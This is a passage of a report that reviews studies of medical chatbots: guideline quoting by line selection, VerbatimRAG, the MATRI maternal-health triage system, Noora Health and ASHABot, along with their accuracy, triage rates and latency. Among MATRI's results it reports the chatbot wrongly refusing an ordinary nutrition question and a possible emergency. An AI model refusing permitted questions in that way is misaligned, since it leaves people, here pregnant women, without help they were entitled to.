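After the system wrote an answer, GPT-3.5 checked whether it addressed the question. If it did, GPT-3.5 cut it down to the most relevant sentences; otherwise, the system sent the fixed refusal. GPT-3.5's judgement was right for 91 per cent of the questions that should be answered, 71 per cent of those that needed a caution, and 96 per cent of those that should be declined.

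Filtering lowered two of the automatic scores and raised the third. The share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the system's answer fell by 13 per cent, and a measure of similarity in meaning fell by 11 per cent. Intersection over union rose by 24 per cent. This score is the number of words in the stretches of text that two answers share, divided by the total length of both, with the shared words counted once.

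Shortening an answer can produce this pattern without making it more accurate. Suppose the reference has 40 words and the system's answer has 100, of which 30 match. The answer then contains 30/40 of the reference words, or 0.75, and intersection over union is 30 / (100 + 40 − 30), or 0.27. If the filter cuts the answer to 40 words, of which 26 match, the share of reference words falls to 0.65 and intersection over union rises to 26/54, or 0.48. The patient has less to read, but the four lost matching words might have been important ones, such as "call your doctor if".

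Zhang and colleagues argue that shortening the answers removed no important clinical detail, because GPT-3.5 had to explain why each shortened answer still addressed the question. This is weak evidence, since an answer can address the question and still omit a warning, and no clinician compared the original and shortened answers.

### Seventeen questions on gynaecological cancer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* (Pearson, Reyburn and colleagues, 2026) tested another narrow, trusted corpus. GPT-4o answered 17 common questions, once on its own and once with passages from two UK charities, Macmillan Cancer Support and The Eve Appeal. Seven specialist nurses, who weren't told which system had written which answer, rated eight of the 17 pairs from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

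Answers with retrieval scored 24.2 out of 30 on average, against 21.5 without. Most of the difference, 2.2 of the 2.7 points, came from higher scores for providing sources and references. Accuracy was 4.14 with the charity texts and 3.98 without, a difference that could be due to chance, and completeness was almost identical. The references may also have shown the nurses which answers used retrieval. Answers with retrieval were about 60 words longer and harder to read.

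The nurses' scale has no category for refusals, and an average quality score doesn't count false answers, so the study can't show whether the charity texts changed the number of either. It is also too small to detect rare errors. If one answer in 20 contained a dangerous mistake, a set of eight answers would contain none about two thirds of the time, and all 17 would contain none about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers saw no prominent safety problems and called for larger studies. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one answer in 100 is dangerous, raters would have to check about 300 answers and find no dangerous ones.

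## Hospital guidelines in England: quoting the source instead of rewriting it

The Japanese and British cancer chatbots wrote their own sentences, so their answers could differ from the source even when the source was good. Extraction quotes the source instead. *SafeLLM*, published by Ive and colleagues in June 2026, compared several extraction methods on guidelines from University College London Hospital (UCLH), the NHS trust in Somerset, and NICE. It used questions that doctors rather than patients would ask, such as the dose of terlipressin, a drug for internal bleeding.

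### From a question to a list of line numbers

The study's main method is line selection, the technique applied earlier to the NHS page on ibuprofen. A language model first reads the question and a list of guideline topics, and picks one topic. It then receives that whole guideline with numbered lines and returns only line numbers, such as "4, 12-18", which ordinary code replaces with the text of those lines.

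The model therefore can't put an invented dose into the answer, but it can still choose the wrong line, miss a line or start from the wrong guideline.

*Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample exchange from the pilot study about how to define a hypertensive emergency, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Line 0 of the sample text defines it as severe high blood pressure with new or worsening organ damage. Line 1 defines hypertensive urgency, in which there is no organ damage. The sample answer is "1", which points to the wrong definition. This is probably a slip in the paper, perhaps from counting the lines from 1 instead of 0. Software that made the same error would quote the wrong definition word for word.

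The model may also choose the wrong guideline, because its instructions are to pick the closest topic if none fits. If a hospital has a guideline on COPD, a long-term lung disease, but none on asthma, a question about asthma would probably return lines about COPD. By contrast, the Japanese chatbots that searched the cancer website declined every question the website didn't cover. Ive and colleagues do not report how often the model picked the wrong guideline.

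Using one guideline also assumes that each question concerns one illness. The researchers argue that this is usually true of urgent problems on a ward, and that guidelines have separate sections for groups such as patients with chronic kidney disease. A doctor whose patient has two urgent problems would have to ask twice and notice any conflict between the answers.

### Results on the hospital questions

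Two of the researchers wrote 96 questions on 24 urgent conditions and made the reference answers by selecting lines from the UCLH guidelines. The average reference answer had 39 words. Recall here is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the system's answer, and precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference.

The simplest method used embeddings to find guideline sections and returned them whole. Depending on the embedding model and index, recall ranged from 0.65 to 0.86 and precision from 0.12 to 0.24. The returned text averaged 174 to 257 words, a lot to read for a 39-word answer.

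The researchers compared this with line selection and three methods in which the model types out the guideline's sentences. In plain copying, the model reproduces the fewest lines that answer the question. In the "safety" method, it gives the smallest set of sentences that answers the question and labels each one as an answer, a required detail or a safety warning. In the "junior doctor" method, it drafts an answer from memory, then selects guideline sentences that support, correct or add to the draft.

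The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that hospitals can run on their own computers. The first row shows the version of whole-section retrieval with the highest recall.

| Method | Words in answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sections | 182 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Plain copying | 45 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Line selection | 109 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
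| Junior doctor | 118 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Safety | 45 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

For a 39-word reference answer, line selection would miss about two words and copying would miss about seven. But line selection's answers were more than twice as long, and nearly half of their words were not in the reference.

### Did every method beat plain copying?

Ive and colleagues write in their abstract that all their approaches outperform asking a model to copy the relevant text, but in their tables copying had the highest F1 score on the UCLH, Somerset and NICE questions with all five language models. On the UCLH questions, the safety method did worse than copying on precision, recall and F1. The claim is true only for the recall of line selection and the junior doctor method.

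F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a hospital, where a missing instruction can do more harm than a superfluous one. A variant treats recall as twice as important:

score = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Copying and line selection both score 0.82 with the figures in the table. With the smaller model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, line selection scores 0.83 and copying 0.81. Line selection is therefore the better choice only if a hospital considers omissions at least twice as serious as unnecessary text.

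Part of line selection's advantage in recall may come from the instructions rather than the line numbers. Ive and colleagues describe the method as finding the minimal set of lines, but their printed prompt asks for the maximum number of relevant lines and instructs the model to include a line when unsure. The copying prompt asks for the minimum. The two methods therefore differed in their instructions as well as their use of line numbers, and a model told to copy generously might have closed some of the gap. The junior doctor method's results hint at this, since its second step also asks for as many sentences as possible and its recall was 0.87, between the other two.

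The study also does not test the main argument for line numbers, which is that a model typing out a guideline can change a word. Ive and colleagues do not report how often this happened. If such changes are rare, line numbers would prevent few errors. They would still guarantee exact wording, though simple code could also check copied sentences against the guideline.

### What the clinicians thought

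Three clinicians from the research team rated the answers that line selection and the safety method produced for all 96 questions. They compared the answers with the original guidelines and did not see the reference answers.

| Rating | Line selection (answers) | Safety method (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 67 | 82 |
| Relevant | 25 | 8 |
| Irrelevant | 4 | 6 |
| Length and content just right | 60 | 49 |
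| Minor omission | 8 | 18 |
| Major omission | 0 | 16 |
| Minor addition | 22 | 12 |
| Major addition | 6 | 1 |

The clinicians judged 95.8 per cent of the line-selection answers at least relevant and found no major omissions in them. The safety method, which was designed to keep safety warnings, included less text. More of its answers were very relevant, but 16.7 per cent had a major omission. When asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, it left out the drug that protects the stomach during treatment, the advice on stomach side effects and the follow-up with heart specialists.

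The finding of no major omissions is uncertain. Four line-selection answers were irrelevant, and an irrelevant answer presumably lacks what the doctor asked for. The clinicians may have counted the unwanted text as an addition rather than an omission. Even if the count of zero is right, 96 answers are too few to rule out a true rate of about 3 per cent. All three clinicians rated the answers to 12 of the questions, and they gave identical ratings for relevance on only three of these and for completeness on six, although most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. One of the three had also helped write the questions.

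The ratings show that line selection leaves out less than the safety method. They don't show whether doctors would prefer it to plain copying, because the copied answers were not rated.

Some omissions come from how the software prepares the text. One question was when a patient with ureteric colic, the pain of a kidney stone moving towards the bladder, can safely go home. The answer listed most of the conditions but not the size and position of the stone, which the guideline gives in a table. The clinicians considered this minor because a doctor could look it up. Ive and colleagues did not test flowcharts or tables, which are common in guidelines elsewhere.

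### Perfect recall in the pilot

The 2025 pilot by Ive and colleagues appeared to have even better recall. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on six UCLH guidelines and reported that it found every line in the reference answers. Precision averaged 0.43 and fell to 0.10 for questions about a hot, swollen joint. Lewis and colleagues suggest that recall may have been higher because the guidelines were few and short.

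The test also combined the results of five runs for each question, which gave the model five chances to find a line. When seven doctors tried the chatbot, it ran only once per question. They found one major omission among 39 answers to prepared questions and another among 16 answers to questions they wrote themselves. They rated 85 per cent of the answers to the prepared questions as very relevant, compared with 44 per cent of the answers to their own. A system that does well on its developers' questions may therefore do less well on questions doctors write themselves.

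The doctors also wanted to know why the model had chosen its lines, so the researchers tried a version of Llama trained to write out its reasoning. Two assessors rated the reasoning in 18 answers and found it very good in 13, slightly flawed in four and seriously flawed in one. These explanations are generated text, so showing them to users would bring back the risk that the line numbers were meant to remove.

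### The missing comparison with rewritten answers

Ive and colleagues present line selection as an alternative to RAG systems that rewrite their sources, but they never ran a rewriting system. All the methods they scored return text from the guidelines. The junior doctor method generates a free-text answer, but only as a step towards choosing sentences.

The nearest comparison is the NICE system that Lewis and colleagues built. It searched 10,195 passages by words and meaning, reranked the results, and gave the model the best ten. In a test of 7,901 generated questions, it ranked the passage each question was based on first 81 per cent of the time and in the top ten 99.1 per cent. Unlike line selection, the system could draw on several guidelines in one answer. The model had instructions to reply that it had found no relevant guideline if the passages didn't help.

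Its accuracy score of 98.7 per cent with GPT-4.1 is not directly comparable with the 95.8 per cent for line selection, because the questions, models and rating scales were different. But it shows that rewriting from a good search can be very accurate, so quoting may add little benefit when a strong model does the writing. Quoting also would not have prevented the omissions behind most of the system's unsafe answers. A fair test would give the same questions, model and guideline to a system that quotes and one that rewrites, and have clinicians rate the answers without knowing which system produced them.

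### Longer national guidelines

The UCLH guidelines average 746 words and the NICE guidelines 5,224. For the NICE test, GPT-4o-mini wrote 500 questions, each describing a patient, and experts reviewed them. The reference answers averaged 28 words. The table gives the average length of the answers and their word recall when the models read a whole guideline.

| Model | Copying: words / recall | Line selection: words / recall | Junior doctor: words / recall |
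|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66 / 0.86 | 223 / 0.89 | 147 / 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69 / 0.89 | 441 / 0.94 | 193 / 0.92 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 46 / 0.83 | 225 / 0.85 | 96 / 0.91 |

Line selection no longer had a clear lead. With GPT-5 mini, it still had the highest recall, but its answers were about 16 times as long as the reference. Copying reached a recall of 0.89 with 372 fewer words. The junior doctor method found the most medical terms with all three models, probably because a draft from memory guides the model's search through a long text. Kim's improved search used a similar approach, which risks leading to the wrong evidence if the first guess is wrong.

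Every method scored lower on the Somerset cancer guidelines, which are about 3,150 words long. Line selection had a recall of 0.57 and copying 0.53. Clinicians had written these reference answers in their own words, so a quotation could be correct and still share few words with the reference.

Searching the guideline first and showing the model only the best sections cut the NICE text to about 835 words. Line selection then found more medical terms than the other methods, but its recall for them was 0.72 to 0.73, compared with 0.85 to 0.94 with the full text. The search had probably removed passages that the answers needed. The word scores can't confirm this, because the published scores match those from the full-text test to four decimal places.

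### Quotations in a written frame

VerbatimRAG, an open-source system from the Austrian firm KR Labs, adds a little generated text to make quotations read like an answer. One model marks the relevant sentences in a document. The system then generates a template, such as an introductory phrase followed by gaps, and fills them with the marked sentences word for word.

Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, entered it in a contest to answer patients' questions about their own hospital records. For each of 100 test cases, the systems received a patient's question, a clinician's shorter version of it and an extract from a record, and had to answer with citations in at most 75 words. The organisers' baseline was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which wrote its own answers and cited sentences from the record.

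The results changed when the organisers finished checking their answer key. In the table, precision is the share of cited sentences that the key marked as essential, and recall is the share of essential sentences that the system cited. The overall score also includes automatic comparisons with reference texts.

| Answer key | VerbatimRAG: precision / recall / overall | Baseline: precision / recall / overall |
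|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | 48.1 / 56.8 / 42.0 | 71.6 / 21.9 / 30.7 |
| Final | 34.3 / 66.4 / 38.6 | 65.3 / 32.8 / 38.1 |

Kovács and colleagues report that VerbatimRAG beat the baseline by 11.3 points when scored with the preliminary key. Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025) also report scores with the final key in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*. With that key, the lead shrank to half a point, and VerbatimRAG came 15th of 24 teams. It still found twice as many of the essential sentences as the baseline, but about two thirds of the sentences it cited were not essential. Line selection had the same trade-off.

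The contest was also a poor test of quotation. Because of the 75-word limit, a model often had to summarise VerbatimRAG's quotations, so many of its answers were not word for word. No clinicians had rated the answers when the organisers published the results.

Exact quotations can still mislead when a model writes the words around them. Kovács and colleagues print one answer in which the model's opening phrase introduces the reasons for an emergency operation on a burst artery. Three sentences quoted exactly from the record follow, but the last is about how well the wound is healing, so the answer presents a note about recovery as a reason for the operation. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates can cause errors and suggest checking them separately.

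A newer version does better at recognising when a text contains no answer. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ACL-Verbatim* on 100 pairs of questions and passages from research papers on language technology, not health. The passage was irrelevant in 53 of the pairs. A small model trained for the task, with 150 million parameters, reached a word precision of 65 per cent and a recall of 45 per cent, compared with 45 and 54 per cent for GLM-5, the best large language model. The small model returned nothing for 60 passages. One of the large models returned nothing for only 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant ones. A hospital could use a model like the small one to decline questions that its guidelines don't cover.

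### What a patient would make of the quotation

Quoting a guideline preserves its accuracy but also its technical vocabulary. One line-selection answer about pancreatitis includes an instruction to call for intensive care if the patient has "GCS ≤ 12", where GCS is a score for level of consciousness. A ward doctor would understand this, but a patient's relative would need an explanation.

Hospital records are harder still. In an example from Soni and colleagues, a patient with sludge in the bile duct asks whether medicine could have cleared it without ERCP, a procedure in which doctors reach the duct with a camera passed through the mouth. A relevant sentence in the record includes the words "retrograde cholangiogram was negative for filling defects". This means an X-ray of the ducts showed no remaining blockage, which is good news the patient would probably not recognise.

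The record also doesn't include the reason medicine would not have been enough, so no quotation from it can fully answer the question. A sample answer written by a model includes the explanation that medicine alone might not have cleared the blockage, and cites a sentence about placing a tube in the duct. This explanation is plausible and easy to read, but the cited sentence doesn't support it.

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had 31 paid raters judge answers to 480 questions, some of them medical questions from the public with source texts from WebMD, a consumer health website. The answers ranged from lists of excerpts to free text by GPT-4. Across all the questions, raters found answers more useful and more fluent as the wording moved further from the source. But checking whether the sources supported a sentence took over 40 per cent longer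 when the model had paraphrased the quotations, and up to three times as long for the freest answers.

On the medical questions, raters found answers more useful only when the model could cut and combine material as well as paraphrase it. When asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoting system returned nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger. The condensed answer is much easier to read, but it omits the closest thing to an answer in the sources, a quoted sentence saying that people may need to check throughout the day. Raters scored how useful an answer seemed, not whether it was correct, so this omission may not have lowered its score.

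The WebMD texts were already in plain language, which probably explains why rewording them added so little. How much a lay reader loses when a system quotes instead of rewording therefore depends mainly on the source. A system that quotes an NHS page for the public, or one of MomConnect's approved cards, can give patients exact wording they understand. A guideline for hospital doctors has to be put into plain language first. If a language model does this while the patient waits, the patient can't check the result against the original without understanding the original. If staff write and check a plain version in advance, the software can quote that version, but staff have to write one for every guideline and revise it whenever the guideline changes.

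## A maternal health chatbot in India that mixes fixed and written answers

MATRI, a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India, sends text written by experts when a woman may be in danger and uses a language model to answer most other questions. Staff can't write a plain answer to every question in advance, but they can write the few that matter most in an emergency. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which university researchers built with the technology company Nivi, a hospital and a public health nonprofit.

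The partners already ran a WhatsApp service that sends women advice for each week of pregnancy. By August 2025 it had enrolled 201,813 women in Assam, the state with India's highest rate of maternal deaths (Rawat, 2026, *Chat-Based Decision Support System for the Maternal Health Journey in Assam, India*). The service followed a script and couldn't answer open-ended questions, but it invited women to type what they wanted to know. The 781 questions they typed in English, Hindi and Assamese became test material for MATRI.

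### What happens to a message

The software first works out whether the woman is pregnant, has recently given birth or is asking about a newborn. It uses the service's record of her pregnancy if there is one, and otherwise looks for phrases such as "trimester" or "since delivery". If it finds none, it assumes she is pregnant.

Next the software judges the risk. It first uses simple rules to check for phrases such as "chest pain" or "seizure". If no rule matches, it compares an embedding of the message, translated into English, with the embeddings of 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A cosine similarity of 0.50 or more with the closest description counts as an emergency. A score from 0.30 up to 0.50 means the woman should get care the same day, and anything lower counts as routine.

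In an emergency, the process stops there, and the woman receives a template that tells her to seek emergency care immediately and says the chatbot can't give emergency advice. Separate templates for suicidal thoughts and domestic violence include helpline numbers.

For all other messages, the software searches a collection of guidelines chosen for maternal health in India. It combines the results of a keyword search and an embedding search, and a reranking model then picks the seven best passages. GPT-4-Turbo writes an answer using only these passages.

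The model must also put a risk label on the first line of its reply, as another check for danger. If the label is "emergency", the software discards the answer and sends the template instead. If either check indicates same-day care, the woman gets the same-day template followed by the written answer.

### An urgent message and a routine one

One example from Jha and colleagues is a pregnant woman's message, "Bleeding heavily since morning". The system treats it as an emergency and sends her only the template. One published pattern is for "heavy bleeding" and would not match her wording, so another pattern or the embedding comparison has to identify the emergency.

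Another woman asks, "What foods increase iron?" Her question matches no rule and is unlike any of the 22 emergencies, so the system searches for guideline passages on diet and iron. The model then writes a reply from them in the language she used.

Some symptoms get different replies during pregnancy and after birth. The chatbot treats a severe headache with changes in vision as an emergency during pregnancy, because it can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that involves high blood pressure. After birth, the same symptoms lead to the same-day template and a written answer. Treating them as less urgent is debatable, since pre-eclampsia can also begin after birth.

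A fever of 102°F (39°C) calls for same-day care in a pregnant woman but is an emergency in a baby a few days old. If a mother writes "fever of 102 since last night" about her newborn without mentioning the baby, the software may answer as if she were pregnant and understate the danger.

### How many emergencies it caught

To test the risk checks, the partners wrote 150 patient profiles, each with symptoms, a stage and the right response. The researchers used these to produce 450 messages in three languages, of which 270 needed emergency or same-day care. The system sent a template for 239 of these 270 messages (89 per cent) and missed 31. It also sent a template for 24 of the 180 routine messages (13 per cent).

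In an earlier run with 150 messages, the system caught 43 of 45 emergencies but only 35 of 45 same-day cases, so most of the women it missed were in less immediate danger.

Jha and colleagues deliberately favour false alarms over missed emergencies, and low similarity thresholds serve that aim. The triage prompt in *Script Gap* (2025), a study of Indian maternal health messages, also tells the model to choose "Emergency" when in doubt. But Jha and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms frighten women, cause needless journeys and add to clinics' workload. A woman wrongly placed in the emergency group also gets the template instead of an answer to her question. Same-day false alarms do less harm because the woman still gets the written answer.

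The rules and the embedding comparison ran first but accounted for only 103 of the 263 templates. The model's own label accounted for the other 160. Even if all 103 were correct, the early checks caught at most 38 per cent of the women who needed care. The model then caught between 81 and 84 per cent of the rest, depending on how many of the 24 false alarms came from each step.

A message that the early checks miss therefore usually has another chance to be caught, but the system's safety depends mainly on a language model's judgement. The 31 missed messages received an ordinary written answer, which may or may not have advised the woman to see a doctor.

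The rules can also miss warning signs. To avoid reacting to "no chest pain", the software ignores a match if a word such as "no" or "without" appears in the 50 characters before it. As described, this would also make it ignore the heavy bleeding in "I have no appetite and heavy bleeding". The published patterns are in English, but the software applies them to the original message, so a woman who writes in Hindi probably depends on the later checks.

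No check can catch a symptom that the woman doesn't mention. *SIM-UT* (2026), which presents a method for testing triage chatbots with simulated users, warns that people may play down their symptoms because they are frightened, can't afford care or don't want to lose a day's work.

### Few templates for real questions

Only 17 of the 781 real questions triggered a template. Three maternal health experts reviewed these responses and agreed with 15. All four emergency messages were correct. The other 13 responses refused questions that the system had classified as off-topic, and two of these refusals were wrong. One was to an ordinary question about nutrition, and the other was to a vague description of pain that could have been a crisis. Refusing a possible emergency is worse than failing to recognize it but still giving an answer.

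If the false-alarm rate from the written test had been the same for real questions, about 100 of the 781 women would have received a needless warning. The invented routine messages were evidently much closer to emergencies than most real questions are. The experts checked only the messages that triggered a template, so their review can't show whether the other 764 included an emergency.

The real questions may contain few emergencies because the partners collected them through a service that couldn't reply. A woman who is bleeding has little reason to write to such a service, but she might write to a chatbot that answers.

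### Finding scattered evidence

A good answer about pre-eclampsia may need the symptoms from one part of a guideline, the blood pressure limits from another and the advice on when to seek care from a third. Jha and colleagues therefore tested the search on 100 questions that a language model wrote to require several passages each, 6.5 on average. Another model labelled which passages contained part of the answer.

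| Search method | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | At least one useful passage in the first ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only (BM25) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 53 |
| Embeddings only | 0.24 | 0.35 | 80 |
| Both merged | 0.29 | 0.40 | 81 |
| Both, with the MedCPT reranker | 0.29 | 0.43 | 88 |
| Both, with a general reranker | 0.34 | 0.48 | 90 |

Recall@5 counts only the top five passages, and a question has 6.5 useful ones on average, so the score can't get much above three quarters. The low figures therefore partly reflect the test. Even so, MATRI's model reads seven passages, and these figures suggest that two or three of them would typically be useful. The answer could easily miss a warning in a passage the search ranked too low.

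The researchers chose the medical reranker, MedCPT, although the general one scored higher. On the real questions, an automatic grader preferred the answers built on MedCPT's choices, and the researchers noticed that MedCPT more often moved danger signs up the list. The same grader rated those answers as less well supported by the retrieved passages, at 2.48 against 1.94 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). MedCPT therefore seems to have improved the advice without making the model keep to its sources.

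### The full system against its parts

The main comparison tested four versions of the chatbot on all 781 real questions: the plain model and standard RAG, each with and without routing to templates. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the answers, and Google's Gemini Pro graded them because a model may rate its own writing too highly. The scores again run from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Quality | Plain model | Plain model with routing | Standard RAG | RAG with routing (MATRI) |
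|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| Flagging emergencies | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Leaving out needless information | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Admitting a lack of knowledge | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| Completeness | 1.63 | 1.67 | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| Replying in the right language | 1.24 | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Support from retrieved passages | – | – | 2.48 | 1.89 |

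Standard RAG gave slightly less correct answers than the plain model, as in several of the earlier experiments with retrieved documents. The full system gave the most correct and most cautious answers, but also the least complete.

At least three quarters of the gain in correctness must have come from the written answers. An answer's score can improve by at most two points, from 3 to 1. If all 17 template answers had improved that much, the average would have fallen by 34/781, or about 0.04, but it fell by 0.18.

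Something else therefore changed when the researchers switched routing on. Perhaps the model becomes more careful when it has to state a risk level before it answers. The language scores also suggest that the templates weren't the only change. Jha and colleagues attribute the drop to templates that exist only in English, but 17 English templates could not have moved the average from 1.24 to 1.31, let alone to 1.83. The table is good evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for the templates, which are valuable in rare emergencies that barely affect an average over 781 questions.

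Three medical professionals also rated 59 of the written answers on the same scale, giving averages of 1.32 for correctness and 1.24 for safety. They found no serious safety problems, though with a sample of 59 the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Two answers had serious factual errors. One suggested that slow growth of the baby might be normal without stressing that a clinician should check it. The other reassured a woman with advice that was right only for a certain week of pregnancy, though she had not said how far along she was and the chatbot had not asked.

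The partners have since tested the chatbot on their service, randomly assigning about 15,000 users to it and a similar number to an intent-based chatbot, which usually sorts a message into a known category and sends a prepared reply. Over 14 days, almost equal shares wrote at least one substantive message (21 and 20 per cent), but users of the new chatbot sent 57 per cent more substantive messages. They may have found it worth returning to, or they may have needed more messages to get what they wanted. Rawat expects a separate evaluation of whether the service as a whole improves care to finish in 2027.

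### When the rules have the last word

Noora Health is a nonprofit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp in India. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes its triage system. A language model translates each message and picks out symptoms from a list of 184. Rules written by clinicians then determine whether it is an emergency, and a nurse replies.

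The researchers tested the chatbot on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. It caught 81 per cent of the emergencies, but 38 per cent of its alarms were false. This test is not comparable with MATRI's, where the results look better, because real messages are short, misspelt and often missing important details.

The results of Noora Health's previous system are more worrying for MATRI. That system used a language model to identify emergencies from a list of danger signs, and it caught only 56.5 per cent of the same emergencies. Replacing the list with precise rules, while leaving the decision to the same model, raised the figure to 83.7 per cent. MATRI's model, which produced most of the correct alarms in its test, also works from a short list of danger signs. It is a different model and also uses retrieved guidelines, but its results on invented messages may not hold for real ones.

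Letting rules decide makes errors easier to trace. The system missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk. Clinicians can widen such a rule themselves, and they have added 48 rules since June 2026. Rules can't fix errors in how the model reads a message. When a woman in her fifth month of pregnancy asked what to do if there was swelling on her baby's lungs, the model recorded that she herself had trouble breathing.

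The two teams' clinicians also disagree about urgency. Jagga and colleagues treat reduced movement of the baby as an emergency from the second trimester, but not in the first, when a woman can't normally feel movement. MATRI classes "Baby moving less than usual" as a same-day problem. Even at Noora Health, two clinicians who labelled the same messages agreed on only 83 per cent of them.

### Passing the question to a nurse-midwife

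When MATRI's passages don't contain an answer, the model should say so, and the woman has to look elsewhere, as when the Japanese cancer chatbots refuse to answer. ASHABot, which Microsoft Research and the nonprofit Khushi Baby built for community health workers in India, passes such questions to people. These workers, called ASHAs, get only three to four weeks of initial training. GPT-4 answers their questions from government manuals and other documents that doctors selected. If it finds no answer, it replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs. The model combines their replies into one answer once at least three agree.

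In *ASHABot* (2024), Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues followed 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan for 107 days. The ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions, and the chatbot replied "I don't know" to 264 of them (16.4 per cent). Only 19 of these received an agreed answer. A reply from one nurse-midwife took 30.75 hours on average, and an agreed answer took 58.59 hours. By then most ASHAs had found the answer elsewhere, and they often overlooked the reply.

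The nurse-midwives accepted only 1,491 of the 6,915 requests to answer a question. They received no pay for the extra work, and some feared that colleagues would judge them for not knowing an answer. Many questions also lacked details the nurse-midwives needed. One user asked how long a pregnant woman can safely walk. The answer depends on her pregnancy, and the nurse-midwife had no way to ask about it, so she left the question unanswered because a wrong reply could do harm.

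The ASHAs nevertheless valued the chatbot because it let them ask basic or embarrassing questions without being scolded. Many trusted it more because it told them when it couldn't answer. After testing it on questions they could already answer, they checked its replies less and less. When its answer differed from a nurse-midwife's, they tended to believe the chatbot. The evidence didn't fully support that confidence. Before the trial, two doctors reviewed samples of its answers and gave average accuracy scores of 94 and 85 per cent.

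Microsoft's undated article *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* reports that 869 ASHAs have since joined and that answers from nurses arrive "within hours", but it gives no measurements. Recruiting more ASHAs won't shorten the wait unless more nurse-midwives have time to reply. Noora Health's nurses answer patients as part of their job, whereas ASHABot added answering questions to the work of nurse-midwives who already ran clinics for several villages.

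## How long each kind of system takes to answer

People who sent questions to MomConnect's helpdesk or to ASHABot's nurse-midwives often waited most of a day or longer. Software answers the same kinds of question in anything from a fraction of a second to, in one radiology experiment, almost half an hour. Generating text usually takes most of that time, so a system that sends stored text is nearly always the fastest.

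### The parts of a delay

For a RAG system, latency is the sum of five parts:

latency = embedding the question + searching + reranking + waiting for the first word + writing

writing time = number of words / words written per second

Users wait for the first word because a model has to process its whole input, including any retrieved passages, before it can start to write. It then produces the answer word by word.

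In *ShiftRAG* (2026), a test on general-knowledge questions, embedding the question took 0.13 seconds and searching took 0.02. Generating the answer took 2.64 seconds, about 95 per cent of the total. Word search is faster than embedding search, averaging 0.0005 seconds against 0.046 in *ShopEase* (2026), a customer support system. Hybrid searches with reranking averaged 0.14 to 0.25 seconds in the same system, but the slowest took 15 to 18 seconds, and reranking did not improve the results.

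Reranking can also save time. In *RAGMark* (2026), reranking took 0.007 to 0.024 seconds, depending on the number of documents, and left the model fewer to read. This cut the wait for the first word by up to 49 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Many chatbots show each word as the model writes it, which is called streaming. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) recommends this because people can start reading before the answer is complete. They then wait only for the first word. On WhatsApp a reply arrives as one message, so the user waits for the full answer. Streaming conflicts with some safety checks. IDinsight's check of each reply against the content cards works only if the software holds the reply back until the check finishes.

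### Longer answers take longer

The more words an answer has, the longer it takes to write. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025), patients at a Berlin hospital who were about to have a hip replacement asked questions, and a doctor typed them into ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and read the replies aloud word for word. The replies averaged 283 words for 12 patients when ChatGPT worked alone, and 91 words for another 12 when it was given a hospital document about the operation and told to use nothing else.

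The researchers did not time the replies, but the length of each reply gives a rough estimate. A model that writes 50 words a second would need 5.7 seconds for the longer reply and 1.8 seconds for the shorter. A doctor reading them aloud at 130 words a minute would need 131 seconds and 42 seconds. In a consultation, reading the answer aloud would therefore take far longer than generating it.

The patients who heard shorter replies asked 52 questions in total and the other patients asked 39, although that difference could be due to chance. Even so, the patients who heard shorter replies heard an average of about 400 words each, compared with 920 for the others.

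Shorter replies also leave less room for mistakes. Doctors found false or misleading statements in 15 of the 39 replies written without the document (38 per cent) and in 5 of the 52 written with it (10 per cent). That is about 1.4 faulty replies per thousand words without the document and 1.1 with it, so much of the improvement may come from the model writing less. Four of the five faulty replies written with the document answered questions that it didn't cover.

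The model probably copied the brief style of the hospital document, since retrieval does not shorten answers by itself. A developer could get similarly short answers by asking the model for 90 words.

### One question, four timings

The table adds up the time each of these parts takes for the ibuprofen question from the start of the report. It takes embedding and search times from *ShiftRAG* and the reranking time from *RAGMark*. The wait before the first word is about 0.10 seconds, the median that *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) reports for Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table assumes a writing speed of 50 words a second and the answer lengths from the Berlin study. For extraction, it assumes line selection, in which the model writes two short replies totalling about five words.

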